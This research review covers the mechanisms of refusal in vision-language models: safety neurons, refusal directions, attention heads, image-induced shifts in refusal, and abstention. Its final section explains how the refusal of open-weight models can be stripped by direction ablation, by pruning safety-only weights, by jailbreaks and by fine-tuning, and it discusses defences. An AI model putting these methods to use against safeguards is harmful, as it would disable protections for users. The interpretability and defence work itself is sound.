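Harmful text and harmful images could shift the backbone along the same refusal direction through different neurons, because many parts of a model can write to one direction. Researchers who have compared the neurons disagree. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal of text depends on a small set of neurons and that images have no comparable set. In *SafeNexus*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) conclude that text, images and sound share one small set.

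### One search for text and for images

Li and colleagues studied ten vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, six adapted and four native. They searched each backbone twice with the same method, once using harmful text and once using harmful pictures.

A picture always comes with some text, and harmful words can hide the effect of a harmful picture. The researchers therefore paired every picture with the same query, harmless on its own, which states that the image shows an activity and asks for detailed steps to perform it. Their detection set, ViSafe-Detect, contains 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless pictures. For the text search, they used 900 harmful requests from public benchmarks and 900 everyday instructions.

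The search starts with probes. A probe trained to separate harmful from harmless content might only learn what weapons look like, so the researchers labeled each example by what the model did. They kept harmful inputs that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, and discarded the rest. For each neuron, they computed

d = (mean activation on refused − mean activation on answered) / standard deviation

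They scored each neuron by the size of d and gave the score the same sign as the neuron's weight in the probe. Neurons that scored more than three standard deviations from their layer's average became candidates, which left about 2,000 of the roughly one million neurons in each model.

Up to this point the evidence is only correlational. For a causal test, the researchers took up to 500 of the top-ranked candidates and replaced the activation of each, one at a time, with its average on safe requests. They measured how far this lowered the probability that the first token opens a stock refusal, averaged over 250 harmful requests. They did the same for 300 control neurons and calculated

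Z = (drop − mean drop for controls) / standard deviation for controls

A candidate counted as a safety neuron if its drop was significantly larger than the controls' drops, after a correction for testing many neurons at once.

To allow for self-repair, Li and colleagues fixed the confirmed neurons at their safe averages and repeated the whole search, for three rounds in all. The first round found only 38 to 78% of each model's text neurons. In Qwen2.5-VL, the three rounds confirmed 76, 22 and 7 neurons. The researchers regard the neurons found later as backups, but some may have missed the top 500 in an earlier round.

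### What the neurons control

The text search found 48 to 130 neurons per model. The image search found 0 to 9, although it also covered the MLP's output channels, which the text search left out.

The researchers then ablated each set as a whole and tested the models on a second benchmark, ViSafe-Eval, which combines 472 harmful intents with eight image conditions and three kinds of query. The image conditions include no image, a blank image, a harmful scene and an image of the request as text. The table gives refusal rates. The "direct" rate is for openly harmful written requests, averaged over all eight image conditions, and the "image only" rate is for a harmful scene with the neutral query.

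| Model | Neurons (text, image) | Direct, intact | Direct, text neurons ablated | Image only, intact | Image only, text neurons ablated | Image only, image neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105, 1 | 84.8% | 12.8% | 62.1% | 37.6% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48, 4 | 93.0% | 6.0% | 56.3% | 30.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92, 3 | 98.3% | 87.2% | 89.2% | 74.7% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73, 1 | 97.0% | 70.0% | 88.7% | 63.1% | 94.3% |
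| InternVL3.5-8B | 82, 5 | 88.3% | 45.2% | 57.8% | 44.2% | 55.7% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77, 9 | 89.3% | 40.4% | 55.4% | 31.1% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100, 9 | 98.3% | 90.3% | 93.4% | 60.7% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130, 8 | 97.9% | 57.9% | 50.8% | 41.6% | 56.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123, 0 | 98.4% | 71.7% | 89.1% | 62.7% | – |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51, 0 | 72.5% | 7.5% | 10.4% | 10.6% | – |

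Ablating the text neurons lowered refusal of direct requests by 43 points on average, while ablating the image neurons changed it by about 1 point. When the neutral query was paired with a harmful scene, ablating the text neurons lowered refusal by 20 points on average, and ablating the image neurons raised it in six of the eight models that had them. General knowledge scores moved by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested.

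Li and colleagues call the text neurons the dominant refusal pathway. That description fits Qwen3-VL-2B and GLM-4.1V, where refusal of direct requests almost disappeared. It fits Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B much less well, since both still refused nearly nine in ten direct requests. Most refusals in those two models must depend on something the search did not find.

The image-only results also suggest more sharing than the neuron counts do. The researchers found the text neurons without using any pictures, yet ablating them lowered refusal of harmful pictures in nine of the ten models. In Gemma and Qwen3-VL-32B, the drop was about as large as for direct requests, and in Qwen3.5-9B it was four times as large. Pictures can evidently trigger refusal through neurons the model also uses for text. But some of the lost refusals may have been over-refusals. The researchers do not report how often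 the models refused harmless pictures with the same query, so it is unclear how much of the original refusal was a response to harm.

The contrast between the two sets is also partly due to their sizes. In Qwen2.5-VL, the text set has 105 neurons and the image set has one. A fairer test would ablate the same number of neurons from each search, even if that meant including image neurons that narrowly missed the significance threshold.

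Adapted and native models do not differ clearly. The search found an average of 80 text neurons and 4 image neurons in the adapted models, and 101 and 4 in the native ones. Attaching vision to a finished language model therefore does not seem to explain why the search found so many fewer image neurons than text neurons. But the comparison includes only four native models, two of them versions of Qwen3.5-9B, and a natively multimodal model may still have learned to refuse mainly from text.

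### Why the image search found so few

A count of zero means little if a model rarely refuses. GLM-4.1V refused only 5.7% of the harmful pictures in the detection set, so the search had very few refusals to analyze. Gemma's count of zero is more informative because Gemma refused over 90% of these pictures, by keyword scoring. But the causal test measured only changes in the first token, so it could miss neurons that matter when the model describes a picture before declining to help.

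Few image neurons passed the test, but ablating them cut refusal of held-out pictures from the detection set by 2.8 to 40 points, with a median of 17. Ablating the text neurons cut refusal of held-out text by 9 to 33 points, with a similar median of 18. The 40-point drop came from ablating a single image neuron in Qwen2.5-VL, which suggests that refusal of these pictures is not diffuse in that model.

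The effect disappeared on the new pictures in ViSafe-Eval, where ablating the image neurons changed refusal by between −6.3 and +3.7 points. Li and colleagues suspect that these neurons respond to surface features of the detection set. The set's makeup supports this explanation. One dataset supplied 82.5% of the harmful pictures, while the harmless ones came from three general photo collections, so a neuron could separate the two groups by their visual style.

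The search did not find image neurons that work across datasets, but this does not establish that the model's response to harmful pictures is spread over many neurons. A search using a detection set with more varied sources might or might not have found a small group of neurons that generalizes.

### Five directions or fifty

After studying neurons, Li and colleagues examined directions to support the claim that visual safety is diffuse. They used generalized eigenvalue decomposition to rank directions by how well each one separates harmful from harmless states. They then ablated the top directions together at one layer, in sets of increasing size.

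They conclude that about five directions capture text safety, but that capturing visual safety takes at least 50. The table shows the drop in keyword-scored refusal for Qwen2.5-VL, the only model for which they report a random-direction control. The "net" columns show the main result minus the random one.

| Directions removed | Text | Text, random | Text, net | Image | Image, random | Image, net |
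|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 33 | 11 | 22 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 40 | 13 | 27 |
| 20 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 37 | 15 | 22 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 53 | 25 | 28 |
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 43 | 16 | 27 |

The effect on text levels off at about five directions, but it is small. Removing 100 directions lowered refusal by only 7 points. If five directions contained the refusal mechanism, removing them should have stopped most refusals, as ablating a single direction did in Arditi and colleagues' experiments. The effect may level off early only because these directions matter little for refusal, however well they separate harmful from harmless text, or because later layers restored the signal. Removing 500 directions lowered refusal by 27 points but also raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, almost twelvefold.

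The image results do not support a minimum of 50 directions either. Li and colleagues point out that the net effect grows from 22 points at five directions to 28 at fifty, but it was already 25 points with one, so nearly all of the measured effect comes from the first direction. The rest of the apparent growth comes from the random baseline, which rises because removing any 50 directions disturbs refusal of pictures. This suggests that image refusal in Qwen2.5-VL depends more on a single direction than text refusal does, at least at the layers tested.

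Results in other models are mixed. In Qwen3-VL-2B, going from 5 to 50 directions increased the image effect from 7 to 42 points. This could reflect a high-dimensional signal or, since there was no random control, general disruption. GLM-4.1V is the only model in which 5 text directions had a large effect, lowering refusal by 48 points, and using 50 lowered it by only 4 more. That is good evidence for a compact text signal, but the model refused pictures too rarely to allow a comparison with images.

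### The case for a shared set

Yu and colleagues looked for neurons in models that accept text, images and sound. They scored each MLP neuron by

importance = length of (average activation × the neuron's output weights)

A neuron scores highly if it is strongly active and writes a large vector to the residual stream. In each layer, the researchers took the 3% of neurons that scored highest on harmful requests and removed any that were also in the top 3% on harmless ones. They did this separately for text alone, text with images and text with audio. The neurons in all three resulting sets form the shared set.

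Masking suppresses the chosen neurons while the model answers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, masking the neurons found with images raised the share of unsafe answers to harmful picture-and-text requests from 29.7% to 59.1%, while masking only the shared set raised it to 52.1%. In VITA-1.5, another model that accepts speech and images, the share rose from 33.7% to 51.4% with the image set masked and to 50.5% with the shared set masked. Masking the shared neurons therefore produced about three quarters of the increase seen with the image set in Qwen2.5-Omni and nearly all of it in VITA-1.5.

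On a second benchmark, which includes text alone and text combined with images, audio or both, masking the shared set raised the share of unsafe answers from 29.1% to 45.2% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 27.7% to 46.5% in VITA-1.5. Masking random neurons, matched by layer, raised it by about one point. Masking the shared set did not change scores on a general multimodal test. The unsafe-answer rates are averages over the four kinds of input, so they do not show how much the defense weakened for each kind.

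Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), a group with several of the same members, used almost the same score in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*. They sorted harmful picture-and-text requests in ten languages by whether the picture or the text carries most of the risk. They describe the overlap between the neurons found for different languages and modalities as moderate, and take this as a sign that safety structures are partly shared.

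Shi and colleagues ran their masking tests on Qwen3-VL-8B. Masking the safety neurons they had identified raised the share of unsafe answers from 30.7% to 51.2% when most of the risk was in the image, and from 19.6% to 58.4% when most of it was in the text. Masking random neurons gave 26.1% and 20.7%, respectively. They also tuned neurons found in one setting and report some improvement in others, but tuning random neurons made the model almost as safe, so this is weak evidence that the settings share safety neurons.

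Li and colleagues studied Qwen3-VL-8B too and found 92 text neurons and 3 image neurons, so a difference between models cannot explain the whole disagreement.

### Whether the method creates the sharing

The two camps define and confirm safety neurons differently:

| | Li and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Channels of the MLP and of the attention output | Entries of the MLP's inner vector |
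| Basis for selection | Difference between refused harmful and answered harmless inputs | High importance on harmful inputs but not on harmless ones |
| Causal test of single neurons | Yes, against 300 controls | No, only of whole sets |
| Replacement value | Average on safe requests | Suppressed activation |
| Text that comes with harmful pictures | The same neutral query for all pictures | Benchmark text plus an instruction to refuse |

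The instruction to refuse is the most serious problem for the claim that text, images and audio share neurons. During the search, Yu and colleagues added the same written passage to every harmful request in all three modality settings, but not to the harmless requests. The passage tells the model that the request is harmful and that it should decline. If 1,000 highly active neurons responded to the words of this passage, they would enter the text, image and audio sets, and the comparison with harmless requests would remove none of them. The intersection would then contain 1,000 "shared" neurons even if the model used three separate groups of neurons to detect harmful words, pictures and sounds.

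Yu and colleagues argue that the instruction is needed because jailbreak requests often fail to activate a model's defenses, so without it the search might find neurons that merely represent harmful content. They also argue that adding it to harmless requests would activate the defenses there too and spoil the control. Both concerns are reasonable, but Li and colleagues avoided the first by keeping only harmful inputs that the model refused without prompting.

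Every setting includes text, which also creates overlap between the sets. The words alone could have activated many of the neurons in a set found with text and images, so it is not a set of image neurons. The same applies to Shi and colleagues, whose requests all combine a picture with text and differ only in which carries more of the risk.

The masking results are stronger evidence. Yu and colleagues tested on separate harmful requests and mention the instruction only in connection with the search and with training data, so the neurons they found seem to affect ordinary safety behavior. Random neurons are again a weak control, but scores on the general test did not change, which suggests that masking did not simply damage the model.

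Masking cannot show that the model recognizes harm in words and pictures through the same neurons. The shared neurons lie mainly in the middle and later layers, where they might help turn any recognized harm into a refusal. This would also explain why Li's text neurons affect refusal of pictures. If so, the model could detect harm differently in text and pictures but process it in much the same way afterward. To check, researchers could list the neurons involved in refusing text and those involved in refusing pictures paired with a neutral query, then ablate equal numbers from each list and test each ablation on both text and pictures.

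### Attention heads

Evidence on attention heads is less informative about whether images and text share them, because the main studies of vision models did not compare the heads that matter for text with those that matter for pictures. *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* reports mostly probe results. Probes trained on a tenth of the data separated harmful from harmless requests with over 80% accuracy for more than half of the heads. Probes trained on only two examples still did so for a small group of heads, which the researchers call safety heads.

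In that dataset, harmful and harmless requests differed only in the picture. A probe on the vision encoder alone reached 94% accuracy, so the heads may have been passing on differences in how the pictures look. On VLGuard, where the harm can be in the picture or the text, the encoder probe performed at chance, while a detector built on the backbone's heads reached 98%. This is better evidence that the backbone combines picture and text into a signal of harm.

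In a causal test in the same paper, setting the outputs of 32 safety heads to nearly zero reduced the refusal rate by 15% and left general ability almost unchanged. Removing 32 random heads is a poor control because it made the model give irrelevant answers. The paper also reports the result inconsistently, later describing refusal as rising when more safety heads are removed. With images optimized to break the model's safeguards, removing 32 heads raised the attack success rate only from 65.1% to 69.9%, while removing 64 raised it to 93.4%.

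The researchers also report that LLaVA has fewer safety heads when vision is added, and suggest that this makes it more vulnerable. But their text-only condition was the same LLaVA model given harmful text without a picture, so the lower count comes from the input, not from training on images. The count is also a count of accurate probes, and probes may detect harm more easily when it is stated openly in words.

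*Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* provides stronger causal evidence by ablating five early-layer heads in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2. The researchers left out heads that also ranked highly on harmless questions about photographs, to avoid ablating heads needed for ordinary tasks. However, they report no ablation of random heads, and these models seldom refuse harmful pictures anyway. In the main evaluation on the same benchmark, LLaVA-1.5 refused about 2% of harmful requests and MiniGPT-v2 about 1%. The five heads may matter for those rare refusals without being a general defense against harmful pictures.

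The paper uses this result to propose a broader theory, in which the models judge safety in early layers, before they understand the input, and understand the danger too late, in the middle layers. The evidence for the second part is non-causal: two-dimensional maps in which harmful and harmless inputs separate around the middle of the network and mix again later, and a count of readable words among each layer's predictions. The harmful and harmless inputs also came from different benchmarks, so their separation in the middle layers could reflect question format as well as harm.

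## How the mere presence of an image changes refusal

Even a blank image can change whether a model refuses a request. Zhang and colleagues attached a plain white picture to written requests that don't mention an image. They tested 17 open vision-language models from nine families. Five of the models can either reason before answering or answer directly, and testing those five both ways gave 22 model settings.

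The requests came from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. Of these, 655 were harmful and 1,319 were harmless but sounded risky, such as how to create a convincing online persona for a harmless prank. The harmless set shows whether a model that refuses more has become better at recognizing harm or just more inclined to refuse.

### The size and direction of the shift

The refusal threshold is c = −½(z(H) + z(F)), where H and F are the shares of harmful and harmless requests refused, and a lower c means more refusal. The effect of the image is then

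shift = c(text only) − c(with image)

so a positive shift means that the image made the model stricter.

Without an image, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1% of the harmful requests and 40.0% of the harmless ones. These rates convert to z-scores of 1.29 and −0.25, which give a c of −0.52. With the blank image, it refused 96.8% and 74.1%, and the z-scores of 1.85 and 0.65 give a c of −1.25. The image therefore lowered c by 0.73, which means the model became much more inclined to refuse. It also became slightly worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as d′ fell from about 1.5 to 1.2.

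The threshold clearly moved in 17 settings, toward more refusal in ten and toward less in seven. The table shows 12 of these 17 settings. Its last column gives the shift when the researchers replaced the image with neutral filler text of the same length in tokens.

| Setting | Harmful refused, text → image | Harmless refused, text → image | Shift, blank image | Shift, filler text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
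| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 71.0% → 89.2% | 5.8% → 23.0% | +0.76 | +0.24 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% | +0.73 | −0.01 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.9% → 92.5% | 4.5% → 15.6% | +0.69 | +0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Instruct | 96.9% → 98.5% | 50.3% → 77.6% | +0.52 | −0.06 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Mixed | 87.2% → 95.4% | 56.8% → 71.9% | +0.48 | +0.08 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning | 76.8% → 77.4% | 3.5% → 6.2% | +0.15 | +0.36 |
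| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.4% → 89.6% | 31.5% → 27.8% | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% | −0.29 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Thinking | 97.5% → 93.4% | 50.8% → 27.8% | −0.54 | −0.05 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, reasoning | 77.1% → 60.7% | 12.9% → 2.4% | −0.64 | +0.41 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Clean | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% | −0.85 | −0.09 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 93.9% → 69.6% | 43.6% → 20.2% | −0.85 | −0.73 |

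These shifts are unlikely to be noise. Of the 17 clear shifts, 16 remained clear after a correction for the 22 comparisons. A second judge model found a clear shift in 18 settings, and wherever both judges found one, the direction was the same. However, the judges only classified whether a model had refused, not whether its answer contained usable harmful content. Where models refused less often, the drop in refusals is therefore an upper limit on the added harm.

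A change in threshold describes some models better than others. Adding an image halved Pixtral-12B's refusal of harmful requests but hardly changed its refusal of harmless ones, so the image mainly made the model worse at telling them apart. The threshold measure, c, still shifted because it changes whenever either refusal rate does. Across all settings, d′, which measures how well a model separates harmful from harmless requests, did not clearly change in 11, fell in 8 and rose in 3. But in the 14 settings where both refusal rates clearly changed, they always moved in the same direction, as expected if the threshold had moved.

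Model size and architecture do not explain why some models become stricter and others looser. The Instruct edition of Qwen3-VL-8B became stricter and the Thinking edition looser. The two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B released with the VLGuard safety dataset also moved in opposite directions. Differences in training could explain these two cases, but not InternVL3.5-8B, which changed direction with the same weights depending on whether it reasoned first. Zhang and colleagues do not settle what causes the difference.

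### Any image, or any longer prompt

The content of the image made little difference in most models. Across the 22 settings, the shift from a blank image correlated at 0.97 with the shift from one ordinary photograph and at 0.93 with the shift from a rotating set of twenty photographs. Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct was an exception, with a shift of 0.64 for the blank image and 0.12 for the twenty photographs.

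Image size also mattered little. In 11 of the 12 settings where the researchers could compare the two, the smallest image produced at least 77% of the shift that the standard image did.

An image also makes the prompt longer, which might affect refusal on its own. The researchers tested matched filler text in 15 of the settings where the image clearly shifted the threshold. The filler moved the threshold far less than the image did in nine settings and in the opposite direction in two. In the other four, which include Gemma-3-12B and MiMo-VL without reasoning, it moved the threshold about as far as the image did or further, so the shift in those settings may have nothing to do with vision.

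### Where the image acts

Four tests were run to find the point at which the image affects the decision to refuse. The simplest uses prompts in which the image comes after the request. Tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the image cannot change the internal states at the request's tokens. Refusal still shifted clearly in 14 of the 19 settings with this order.

Adding an image after the request therefore doesn't change the harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues read from the request's last token, so the image must change refusal in some other way. The model could still reassess the harm at later tokens, which have access to the image, and Zhang and colleagues make no claim about whether its judgment of harm changes.

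In the second test, the researchers kept the image in the prompt but stopped all later positions from attending to it:

| Model and requests | Refused, text only | Refused, with image | Refused, image blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL, harmful | 93.9% | 67.9% | 96.0% |
| MiMo-VL, harmless | 42.6% | 19.9% | 52.7% |
| LLaVA Clean, harmful | 61.1% | 29.2% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA Clean, harmless | 20.0% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
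| LLaVA Mixed, harmful | 87.0% | 95.6% | 91.0% |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmless | 54.3% | 67.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, harmless | 46% | 82% | 55% |
| Kimi-VL, harmless | 10% | 26% | 17% |

Blocking attention moved refusal back toward the text-only rate in every model, though the result for Kimi-VL, based on 100 requests, was not clear. The most specific evidence comes from Qwen3-VL-8B, where the image caused the model to refuse 37 requests that it had answered in text. Blocking reversed 27 of these refusals, but only 3 of the 45 that occurred both with and without the image. Blocking attention in just the last nine of the model's 36 layers had no clear effect, so the relevant information must leave the image positions before those layers.

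MiMo-VL's complete reversal, apparently the strongest result in the table, may not be specific to images. Filler text shifted this model nearly as far as the image did, so blocking attention to any long insertion might have the same effect. With the block in place, MiMo-VL also refused 10 points more harmless requests than it did in text, even though information from the image could no longer reach the answer. The likely cause is the block itself or the later tokens' changed positions in the prompt. Blocking attention to filler text would be a useful control. In the LLaVA models, the image comes before the request, so the test cannot distinguish a change in how the model reads the request from a change at the final step.

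The third test measured how far the state at the last input token extended along a refusal direction. The researchers computed this direction by Zhao's procedure and used text-only requests to work out how its strength relates to refusal. They then predicted how much refusal of harmless requests should change with the image:

| Model | Observed change (points) | Predicted change (points) |
|---|---|---|
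| Qwen3-VL-8B | +27.6 | +15.4 |
| LLaVA Clean | −16.6 | −13.3 |
| MiMo-VL | −23.7 | −50.8 |
| Kimi-VL | +19.0 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA Mixed | +15.2 | −0.2 |

In the first three models, the signal moved in the same direction as refusal before the model wrote anything. The predicted 51-point drop for MiMo-VL is impossible, however, because the model refused only about 44% of these requests in text. The relation between signal and refusal in text evidently does not hold for that model's states when an image is present.

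The results for Kimi-VL and LLaVA Mixed are hard to explain with this one direction alone. In Kimi-VL, the signal distinguished refused from answered text requests very well (AUROC 0.94), yet it did not rise when the image made the model refuse more. In these models, the image may act through another direction, or it may affect the decision only after the model begins its answer.

In the fourth test, the researchers changed Qwen3-VL-8B's activations directly. They averaged the shift that the blank image causes at the last input token, halfway through the network, and added it to the activations for 100 harmless requests without an image. Refusals rose from 44 to 65, compared with 81 when the image itself was present. Subtracting the shift when the image was present lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Adding or subtracting a random direction of the same size had no clear effect.

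A change at one layer and one token therefore reproduces or cancels about half of the image's effect. The other half could come from variation between requests, which an average leaves out, or from later tokens that attend to the image directly. A further experiment could split the average shift into the part along the refusal direction and the rest, as Zou and colleagues did with harmful images, and add each separately.

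### Whether refusal depends mainly on the text

Li and colleagues concluded that refusal depends "primarily on the text query", but they limited this disputed conclusion to the requests they tested. They had kept only the 472 of 992 candidate requests that at least eight of their ten models refused as plain text.

Five models appear in both studies, so it is possible to compare what a blank image did to each set of requests:

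| Model | Harmful requests chosen for consistent refusal | Harmful OR-Bench requests | Harmless OR-Bench requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% → 95.6% | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% → 98.5% | 96.9% → 98.5% | 50.3% → 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% → 97.0% | 97.1% → 97.9% | 40.6% → 42.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% → 98.3% | 99.2% → 99.1% | 87.4% → 83.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% → 91.2% | 95.4% → 89.6% | 31.5% → 27.8% |

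The two studies largely agree about harmful requests. They differ most on Qwen3-VL-8B, where adding an image hardly changes refusal of harmful requests but greatly increases refusal of harmless ones that sound risky. A ceiling effect explains this well. A shift of 0.73 would raise a refusal rate of 50% to about 77%, but a rate of 97% only to 99.5%.

A large shift toward less refusal would be visible despite the ceiling, since the same shift in reverse would lower 97% to 87.5%. The choice of models probably matters more here. The three models that loosened the most, MiMo-VL, LLaVA Clean and GLM-4.6V-Flash, were not among the ten that Li's team tested. The closest case among those ten was GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, whose refusal rate fell from 79.2% to 71.8% with a blank image.

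OR-Bench is also a selected set. Its harmless requests are ones that text models tend to refuse, which leaves unusually large room for change, so we can't assume that the 34-point rise in Qwen3-VL-2B is typical of everyday use. "Primarily" is defensible if it means that changing a question from innocent to openly harmful affects refusal more than adding an image does. But the image does matter for borderline requests, so "primarily" is wrong if it means that images hardly matter in general. Testing requests across the whole range from innocent to harmful would show how much of that range is borderline.

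Li's results on everyday questions also show that the mere presence of an image can increase refusal. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 6.1% of these questions in text, 15.3% with a blank image, 37.1% with a harmless photograph and 41.6% with a harmful picture. Most of the increase was already present with the harmless photograph. The image's content mattered more in Qwen3-VL-32B, which refused 8.8% with a harmless photograph and 24.8% with a harmful picture.

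### Refusing for lack of visual evidence

Some of these extra refusals may have nothing to do with harm. For example, a model given a question and an unrelated photograph might reply that the picture does not show the answer. The judge in the blank-image study separated direct from indirect refusals but did not sort them by reason, so the stricter settings could include refusals of this kind. If so, part of the effect would come from the image giving the model a new reason to decline rather than lowering its threshold for harm.

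Two studies examine such refusals directly. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) gave three models ordinary questions about images, with and without what they call a safety-constrained instruction. The instruction tells the model to abstain unless the evidence is clearly visible, and doesn't mention harmful requests. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images, it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention rate from 0 to 32%.

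They argue that the model still gets the answer from the image but does not output it. They blurred the image heavily and measured how much the logit of the model's first output token fell. Blurring still lowered this logit when the model abstained. But the first token of an abstention usually belongs to a phrase such as "Not visible", so the test shows that the image affects the decision to abstain, not that the model has the answer available. Tracking the logit of the answer the model gave without the instruction would be more informative.

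Their intervention is better evidence. They took the difference between the model's mean states on questions it abstained from and questions it answered, and subtracted it from the model's states. The table shows the results under the cautious instruction. GQA tests reasoning about relations in a scene, and POPE asks whether an object is present.

| Model and test | Abstained | Correct | Incorrect |
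|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQAv2 | 32% → 9% | 63% → 81% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GQA | 28% → 5% | 53% → 63% | 19% → 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, POPE | 56% → 1% | 41% → 68% | 3% → 33% |
| Phi-3-Vision, POPE | 36% → 10% | 55% → 85% | 9% → 5% |

On VQAv2, most of the answers Qwen recovered were correct, so the model often had the information it needed to answer. On POPE, only about half were correct, which is no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions. Many of those abstentions may have been justified, or the steering may have damaged the answers. Phi-3-Vision's result on POPE fits the researchers' account much better. The researchers do not compare their direction with one for refusing harmful requests, so we cannot tell from this study whether the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism.

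Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, come closer to answering that question by sorting refusals by their stated reason. They gave three models 900 harmless questions that the accompanying images cannot answer, for instance because the question has a false premise. Without further instructions, the models refused 14 to 35% of them. An instruction to refuse when evidence is lacking raised the refusal rate by 19 to 45 percentage points. An instruction to refuse only unsafe requests changed it by −2 to +13 points.

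The largest of those increases was in InternVL3-2B, whose refusal rate rose 13 points under the safety instruction. Only 1.3% of its responses cited safety, and most of the added refusals cited missing evidence or gave no clear reason. A warning about one kind of problem can apparently make a model more likely to refuse, with the reason it gives depending on the question. This fits the proposal by Son and colleagues that models first commit to refusing and then specify why, though the other two models showed much less of this effect.

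Suresh and colleagues also computed a direction from questions that each model naturally refused or answered. Steering along this direction increased refusal in all 21 combinations of model and instruction, by 1 to 15 points. Random directions and directions computed from shuffled labels did not clearly increase refusal. The steered models still complied with all 704 requests to describe an image.

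Of the new refusals, 43 to 82% cited missing evidence, and almost none cited safety. The direction may be specific to missing evidence, or it may push the model toward refusal in general. The questions were harmless and unanswerable, so a general push would probably have produced the same explanations. Steering along this direction on harmful requests, and along a harm-based direction on unanswerable questions, would distinguish the two possibilities.

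*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) makes part of that comparison in text models. It steers them along an abstention direction and a safety-refusal direction, using the same layer and strength for both. On one test question, which asks who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, changing the direction changed the reason given for not answering. Llama 3.1 replied that there is no record of such a person when steered toward abstention, and that it could not provide information on that when steered toward safety refusal. Gemma 3, steered toward safety refusal, replied that an answer would be sexually suggestive.

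Ablation also suggests a partial overlap between safety refusals and other refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, many refusals unrelated to safety remained after the safety direction was removed. However, only the Gemma result compares a model with its own earlier behavior, because Llama and Qwen were tested on requests that Gemma had refused.

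## What localization means for the removal of refusal from open models

The usual argument about open models is that localized refusal is easy to remove. If refusal depends on a small part of the model, and that part does little else, then anyone with the weights can disable refusal while leaving other abilities mostly intact, as Arditi and colleagues did by ablating one direction.

The argument can fail if refusal is so entangled with other abilities that removing it ruins the model. Spreading refusal over more components doesn't necessarily protect it from removal, since those components may all write along one direction that can still be ablated.

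Open-weight models are directly exposed to the removal of refusal because anyone can download their parameters and edit them. Users who reach a model only through an interface cannot read or edit its internal states. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeuronGuard* that developers cannot control how people modify the weights after release, so any protection has to be in the model before then.

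Prompts alone can still weaken the same mechanism. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that six kinds of jailbreak reduced activation along the refusal direction, by up to 83%. In one version of Gemma 2 9B, a jailbreak drew harmful answers to 82% of requests. Adding the refusal direction back while the model answered lowered this to 0%, whereas adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. The concentration of refusal in one direction may therefore matter for closed models too, although these experiments used open ones.

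### The weights that matter only for refusal

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) made an early version of the argument in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. In two Llama 2 chat models, they estimated how much each weight mattered for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions. They isolated the weights that mattered only for refusal, which made up about 3% of the parameters. They did the same for the rank-one matrices that add up to each weight matrix, and isolated about 2.5% of them.

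Removing under 3% of the weights in the 7B model stopped nearly all refusals, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally. Random guessing would score about 0.38 on these tests, so a model at 0.5 has lost about two fifths of its advantage over guessing. Removing ranks instead could reduce accuracy less. In one case, the model stopped refusing 71% of harmful requests in normal use and over 90% under two kinds of attack, and its accuracy was still 0.58. However, the researchers scored refusal by keywords, so these figures may overstate the harm.

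When the researchers instead removed the weights with the highest safety scores, whether or not ordinary tasks needed them, accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing, so the weights most important for refusal were evidently important for much else. The 3% is therefore better understood as the part of the refusal mechanism that someone can remove with little loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks than as the whole mechanism.

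### Freezing the critical weights

If fine-tuning undoes refusal by changing these weights, freezing them should prevent it. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on small numbers of harmless examples while keeping the top-ranked safety weights fixed. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model then failed to refuse:

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
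|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

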